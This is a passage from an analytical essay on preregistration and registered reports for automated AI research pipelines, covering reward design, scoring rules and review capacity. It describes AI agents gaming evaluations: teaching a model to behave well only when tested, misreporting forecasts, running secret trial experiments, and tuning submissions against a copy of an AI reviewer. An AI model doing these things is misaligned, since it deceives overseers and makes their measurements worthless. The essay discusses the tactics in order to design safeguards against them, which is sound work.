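The same distinctions apply when AI agents do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and a score measures the agents' success. The title of Anthropic's August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, combines two claims that call for different treatment.

To show that automated researchers *can* mitigate a failure, a team needs only one fix that works. The search for that fix is exploratory. Agents may try hundreds of ideas, and listing them in advance would defeat the purpose of the search. But the team can register the final test of the chosen fix, scored on data that the agents couldn't use while searching.

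The claim that agents *reliably* fix alignment failures is about a success rate, and a team can register almost everything that determines it: which failures the agents will face, how many attempts they get at each, what score counts as success, and how to treat crashed runs. Without such a plan, a team could leave out the failures that the agents didn't fix, or count only the best of several attempts. The number of failures tested also matters, because even if agents fixed 20 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would start at 83%. That interval would apply only to failures like the 20 chosen.

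Two further claims would suit a registered test. The first is that a fix leaves the model's other abilities intact, and the plan would have to state the largest acceptable loss. The second is that the fix also works on a different model, and a team could register the test before that model exists, as in the next-model protocol. An explanation of why a fix works usually comes from studying it afterwards, so it should be treated as exploratory at first.

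A registered plan can't guarantee that the score measures alignment. An agent might raise the score by teaching the model to recognize the test and behave well only during it. Reviewers of the plan could ask for a second measure of the same failure, built by other people and hidden from the agents until the search is over. If the first score improves and the second doesn't, the agents have probably found a way to raise the first score without fixing the problem.

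## What acceptance on the plan rewards, and how it can be gamed

When acceptance doesn't depend on results, an author can still optimize for the reviewers' opinion of the plan. So can an AI agent whose developer rewards it for Stage 1 acceptances. Designing a good study is one way to win reviewers over, but other ways take less work.

### Plans that please reviewers and teach little

Suppose the email company's pipeline earns a reward for every plan that a journal accepts.

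| Strategy | What the pipeline might submit | Can Stage 1 reviewers detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly certain hypothesis | A filter trained on a million emails beats one trained on a thousand | Usually, if they have to estimate the chance of each outcome. Not if the pipeline learned the answer from a secret trial run |
| A weak baseline | The new filter beats a method that nobody has used for ten years | Yes, if they know the field. Poor tuning is harder to spot unless the plan includes a quality check on the baseline |
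| A polished plan for a trivial question | Whether the filter is more accurate on Tuesdays than on Thursdays | Yes, but they can't reject it for this at a venue that ignores importance, such as PCI Registered Reports |
| Many submissions | 200 variations on one plan, spread over several journals | Rarely, because each reviewer sees one plan. Editors would have to compare records |

Human authors don't seem to rely much on safe hypotheses. In Scheel and colleagues' sample, the first hypothesis was supported in only 44% of registered reports, and that share would probably be higher if most authors had tested near-certainties with adequate power. With publication promised, authors don't need a positive result to get published, but a company that wants favorable results about its own product still has a reason to choose safe hypotheses.

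Mass submission is a newer problem, since writing a plan used to take weeks. If reviewers wrongly accept 5% of worthless plans and judge each one independently, a pipeline that submits 20 such plans has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance, the same as the chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent tests at the 5% level when there are no real effects. The pipeline tries many reviewers instead of many analyses, and it can use each rejection letter to improve the next attempt.

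### Maziarz's novelty games

A researcher can also choose a sound plan because of the result it is likely to give. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepted for the Philosophy of Science Association's 2026 meeting, Maziarz argues that this could defeat even ideal preregistration. Maziarz thinks the replication crisis, in which many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the study, will continue in fields where many teams work on the same question, even if every team writes a complete plan and follows it.

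Maziarz argues that results that differ from the existing literature help researchers publish and advance their careers, and that results are fragile, meaning that they depend on small, defensible choices of design and analysis. Researchers therefore have a reason to register designs that differ from published ones, in the hope of a different result. He calls this "pre-hacking", and the competition it creates a pre-hacked novelty game. For example, a drug company can compare its product with a plain sugar pill or with a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects. The plain pill may make the drug look better, because patients who notice no side effects can guess that they aren't getting the drug.

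There is good evidence that results are fragile. Maziarz cites Holzmeister and colleagues, who pooled 19 social science projects and found that differences in design changed results about as much as differences in analysis did.

Suppose 20 teams each run the treadmill experiment with 266 people, and walking has no effect. If they all use the same design, about one team will get a significant result by chance. Now suppose they use 20 different designs, and the true effect averages zero but varies between designs with a standard deviation of one word. About five of the 20 studies (25%) will be significant, some in favour of walkers and some in favour of sitters. Most of these won't be false positives in the usual sense, because the effect under those designs really isn't zero, but they will still contradict each other as claims about whether exercise helps memory.

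The evidence that researchers play such games is weaker. Maziarz cites a finding that early replications of clinical trials contradict the first result more often than chance would predict. But first results also tend to be exaggerated, so later studies would often disagree with them even if nobody was seeking novelty. The argument also holds only if researchers can guess which design will give the contrary result. Otherwise, an unusual design only gives them another random draw. Maziarz suspects that experienced researchers have this knowledge but doesn't measure it. An agent that can do trial runs quickly and with little compute can get it much more easily.

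Registered reports weaken the first premise, because a contrary result can't help a study get accepted at Stage 1. Surprising results may still bring citations and press coverage, and a journal that considers novelty may prefer an unusual design. Maziarz himself accepts that the format seems better at getting null results published, and that it encourages replications whatever their results.

The second premise applies to registered reports as much as to any other study. Twenty accepted plans with 20 designs would produce conflicting results, but readers would see all 20 and could investigate why they differ. Sometimes the conflict is useful. Maziarz mentions trials of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab that found large benefits in patients selected for a particular biomarker, while a later trial that excluded the patients most likely to benefit found no significant benefit. Both results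 can be right because the trials studied different patients. His argument therefore shows a limitation of registered reports, which is that accepting plans separately doesn't coordinate research across a field. Journals could reduce this limitation by asking several teams to run the same plan, or one team to vary the design deliberately.

### Whether surprising results deserve the space

Ignoring results when deciding what to publish has a drawback if readers can't keep up with everything. Frankel and Kasy (2022), in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, model a journal whose readers use its findings to choose a policy. A null result that leaves the policy unchanged takes up readers' attention without improving any decision, so the best rule for an immediate decision is to publish results that change beliefs enough.

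Suppose schools are deciding how much exercise to schedule before lessons. Before the study, their best guess is that it adds nothing to recall, with a standard deviation of σ = 2 words. If the study's estimate has a standard error of *S*, and publishing is worthwhile only if it moves the schools' best guess by at least *m* words, the journal should publish estimates that are at least

*m* × (1 + *S*² / σ²)

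words from zero. For the treadmill experiment, *S* is 0.74. With *m* = 1, the threshold is 1.14 words, so the journal would reject the psychologist's result of 0.4 words. This rule is not a test of significance. It would let through an estimate of 1.2 words with a p-value of 0.10, and reject a highly significant estimate of 0.5 words from an enormous study.

Frankel and Kasy also prove that published estimates are biased if the chance of publication depends on the estimate. For example, suppose a journal publishes only results with p < 0.05 and walking really adds 0.74 words. The published studies would then report an average gain of about 1.8 words. If walking had no effect, every published 95% confidence interval would miss the true value, because the journal would publish only intervals that exclude zero.

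If a journal wants ordinary statistics to stay valid, it can select papers only on their precision, which is roughly what Stage 1 reviewers do when they demand a larger sample. In an extended version of the model, null results can also be worth publishing, especially precise ones, because a later, noisier study might otherwise mislead people.

The argument for selecting papers by their results assumes that authors report their estimates honestly. An extension of the argument lets authors choose how precise to make a study, but still assumes they don't p-hack. If authors can search for extreme results, a rule that favours such results will attract the least reliable ones, so the argument becomes weaker as gaming gets easier.

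Frankel told the American Economic Association that the argument applies to a world where some gatekeeper has to direct attention because publishing all the data isn't possible. Online, a journal can separate publishing from directing attention by publishing every completed registered report and letting editors highlight the few that should change a decision. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy, 2021) considers a similar publication system whose parts serve different functions. Readers who want an unbiased estimate would have to use the full collection, not the highlights.

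### When an analyst needs a plan

Kasy and Spiess (2024), in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, ask when a plan is the right constraint. In their model, an analyst who always wants a favourable decision reports to a decision-maker, such as an editor or a drug regulator. The analyst can hide results but can't falsify them, and the decision-maker doesn't know which results exist.

A plan can help only if the analyst knows something the decision-maker doesn't and the two want different things. If they want the same thing, the analyst can choose the best analysis after seeing the data. If the analyst has no extra knowledge, the decision-maker can write the rule alone. Researchers usually meet both conditions, since they know which hypotheses are promising and which experiments are feasible, and they want to be published.

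For a hypothesis test, it is best to let the analyst choose any valid test before seeing the data, then assume the worst about every result that the test needs but the analyst doesn't report. Kasy and Spiess compare this with simpler rules in an example with up to ten experimental results. If the decision-maker takes the reported results at face value, the false-positive rate is close to 50% instead of 5%. Requiring all ten results prevents this, but then a single failed experiment is enough to block a true finding. With a plan, the analyst can say beforehand which experiments will be available, and the test detects true effects much more often.

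Hiding results works only if the analyst can plausibly deny that they exist. If an outside party keeps the complete log of an automated pipeline, the analyst can no longer plausibly deny them, and the decision-maker can demand every result in the log.

### A reward fixed before the run

An operator could apply these ideas to an automated research pipeline. Independent reviewers would score the agent's plan, and the operator would then set the reward. The agent would receive it on completion whatever the result, provided it had followed the plan and passed the quality checks, as in-principle acceptance also requires.

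The score should make a nearly certain hypothesis worth less than an open question. One way is to pay for expected information. If the hypothesis has a probability *p* of being true and the test always gives the right answer, the expected information in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 this is 1 bit. At *p* = 0.95 it is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. The agent would therefore need three or four tests at *p* = 0.95 to earn as much as it would from one at *p* = 0.5.

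The payment has to account for the mistakes that real tests make. The expected information is then *H* of the overall chance of a positive result, minus the average uncertainty about the result that would remain if one already knew whether the hypothesis was true.

| Probability that the hypothesis is true | Perfect test | Test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 0.48 bits |
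| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.02 bits |

Without the subtraction, an agent could earn a full bit by presenting a coin toss as an experiment, because the result is completely unpredictable.

A question can also be informative without being important. The one about Tuesdays and Thursdays may well have a probability near 0.5. Reviewers could therefore multiply the bits by the value of the decision that the answer would inform. This takes account of Frankel and Kasy's concern for decisions without selecting on results, because reviewers estimate the value before the run.

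### Getting an honest probability

If the agent supplies the probability itself, it can cheat by overstating its uncertainty. An agent that believes a hypothesis is 95% likely can report 50% and collect 1 bit instead of 0.29.

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that the honest forecast has the highest expected score. For example, the logarithmic rule gives a score of log₂ of the probability that the forecaster assigned to what happened. This score is never positive, so it works as a penalty. If we assume a perfect test for simplicity, an agent that believes an outcome is 95% likely and reports 95% loses 0.29 bits on average. If it reports 50%, it loses 1 bit whatever happens, so lying lowers its expected score by 0.71 bits.

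Adding this penalty to the payment for information does not make honesty the best strategy. The honest agent nets 0.29 − 0.29 = 0 bits, and an agent that reports 50% nets 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that reports 80% gets 0.72 for information and loses 0.42 on average, so it nets 0.30 bits.

A cleverer scoring rule wouldn't solve this. Kasy and Spiess show that getting an analyst to reveal private knowledge truthfully is equivalent to using a proper scoring rule. They also restate a result by the statistician Savage that, under any such rule, an honest forecaster's expected payment is a convex function of the forecaster's belief, so its graph can't bulge upwards in the middle. The graph of expected information does bulge upwards, peaking at 50%. Therefore, no payment based only on the analyst's report and the result can both reward open questions in this way and make honest reporting the analyst's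 best strategy.

The probability used in the information payment has to come from someone other than the agent, such as a panel of reviewers who forecast the result before the run and are paid through a scoring rule. The agent can still make a forecast for a small bonus, equal to its logarithmic score minus the panel's. Because it can't change the panel's score, it still does best by forecasting honestly. It earns nothing for repeating the panel's forecast. The bonus has to be small because an agent that had secretly run the experiment would earn the most from it.

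### A public register of every hypothesis

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a central, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. The pipeline would send the registration request automatically, so registering would take almost no effort and skipping it would have to be deliberate. Failed hypotheses would stay on record, and developers could use them to teach future systems what doesn't work.

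The repository would help with Maziarz's problem, because readers could see how many agents had tested the same idea. That number may be large, since different models often propose similar hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four providers about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses extending each paper. For the materials science papers, hypotheses from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical in meaning, and repeated answers from one model averaged 0.72. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6. The biology papers gave similar figures.

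Bisht and colleagues also suggest using the register to train agents to pursue hypotheses that others haven't tried. That could correct the overlap, but it would also reward agents for differing from the literature, the incentive Maziarz blames for novelty games. Rewarding a new question is safer than rewarding a new design for an old one, provided the repository can distinguish the two.

Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that getting everyone to agree and comply would be hard. A user who controls the pipeline can remove the request from the code or run trials before switching it on, so journals, funders or the companies that supply the models would need to enforce the rule.

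### Who would read the plans

If every registered hypothesis also needed a Stage 1 review, there would be far too few reviewers. A pipeline that writes a plan every ten minutes produces 144 a day. With two reviewers per plan and three hours per review, reviewing them would take 864 hours, or an eight-hour day for 108 people. Real plans can also be long. According to *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025), ten additional plans for follow-up papers in one project came to 368 pages.

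One response is to require submitters to review each other's work, so that reviewing capacity grows with submissions. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) analyses a pilot at the US National Science Foundation in which applicants had to review each other's proposals or lose their place in the competition. But the scheme gave a bonus for good reviews, which discouraged reviewers from backing a risky proposal if they expected the others to dislike it. Agents built on the same few models might agree too easily, and one operator's agents could favour each other.

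Editors can also limit the volume of plans to review. They could cap open plans per responsible person, or charge a deposit refunded on completion. Near-duplicates could share one review. Most hypotheses could stay in the register unreviewed, and only those whose authors want a promise of publication would go through Stage 1.

AI reviewers could handle more plans, but little evidence shows how well they judge research that has no results yet. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) finds few studies that have tested language models on proposals. In one, the models' comments on six proposals were useful in places but not good enough to replace human reviewers. In another, at a single physics facility, the models' scores agreed strongly with experts' scores. The one published attempt to score national funding proposals used 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994.

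More research exists on language models' scores for finished papers. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes weak to moderate correlations between such scores and measures of research quality. The scores were about as good when the model was given only the title and abstract as when it was given the full text. This is a bad sign for Stage 1 review, which depends on details of the method that an abstract leaves out. Abstracts also usually state the results, so the scores may have been based on those. The paper also warns of possible biases for or against certain methods and topics.

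For now, it seems safer to give AI reviewers a limited role. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a funding process that rejects a proposal without full review only if a language model and two human reviewers all judge it weak. At Stage 1, a model could check for missing fields, near-duplicates and mistakes in the power calculation, while people decide whether the baseline is fair and the question is worth asking.

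Before giving a model a larger role, a journal could test it on plans with planted flaws, as Emerson and colleagues did with human reviewers of a finished trial. The journal would need to repeat the test regularly with new flaws. A pipeline rewarded by an AI reviewer can submit thousands of drafts to a copy of that reviewer and keep the highest-scoring one, so a reviewer that judges human plans well may still be easy for an agent to fool.
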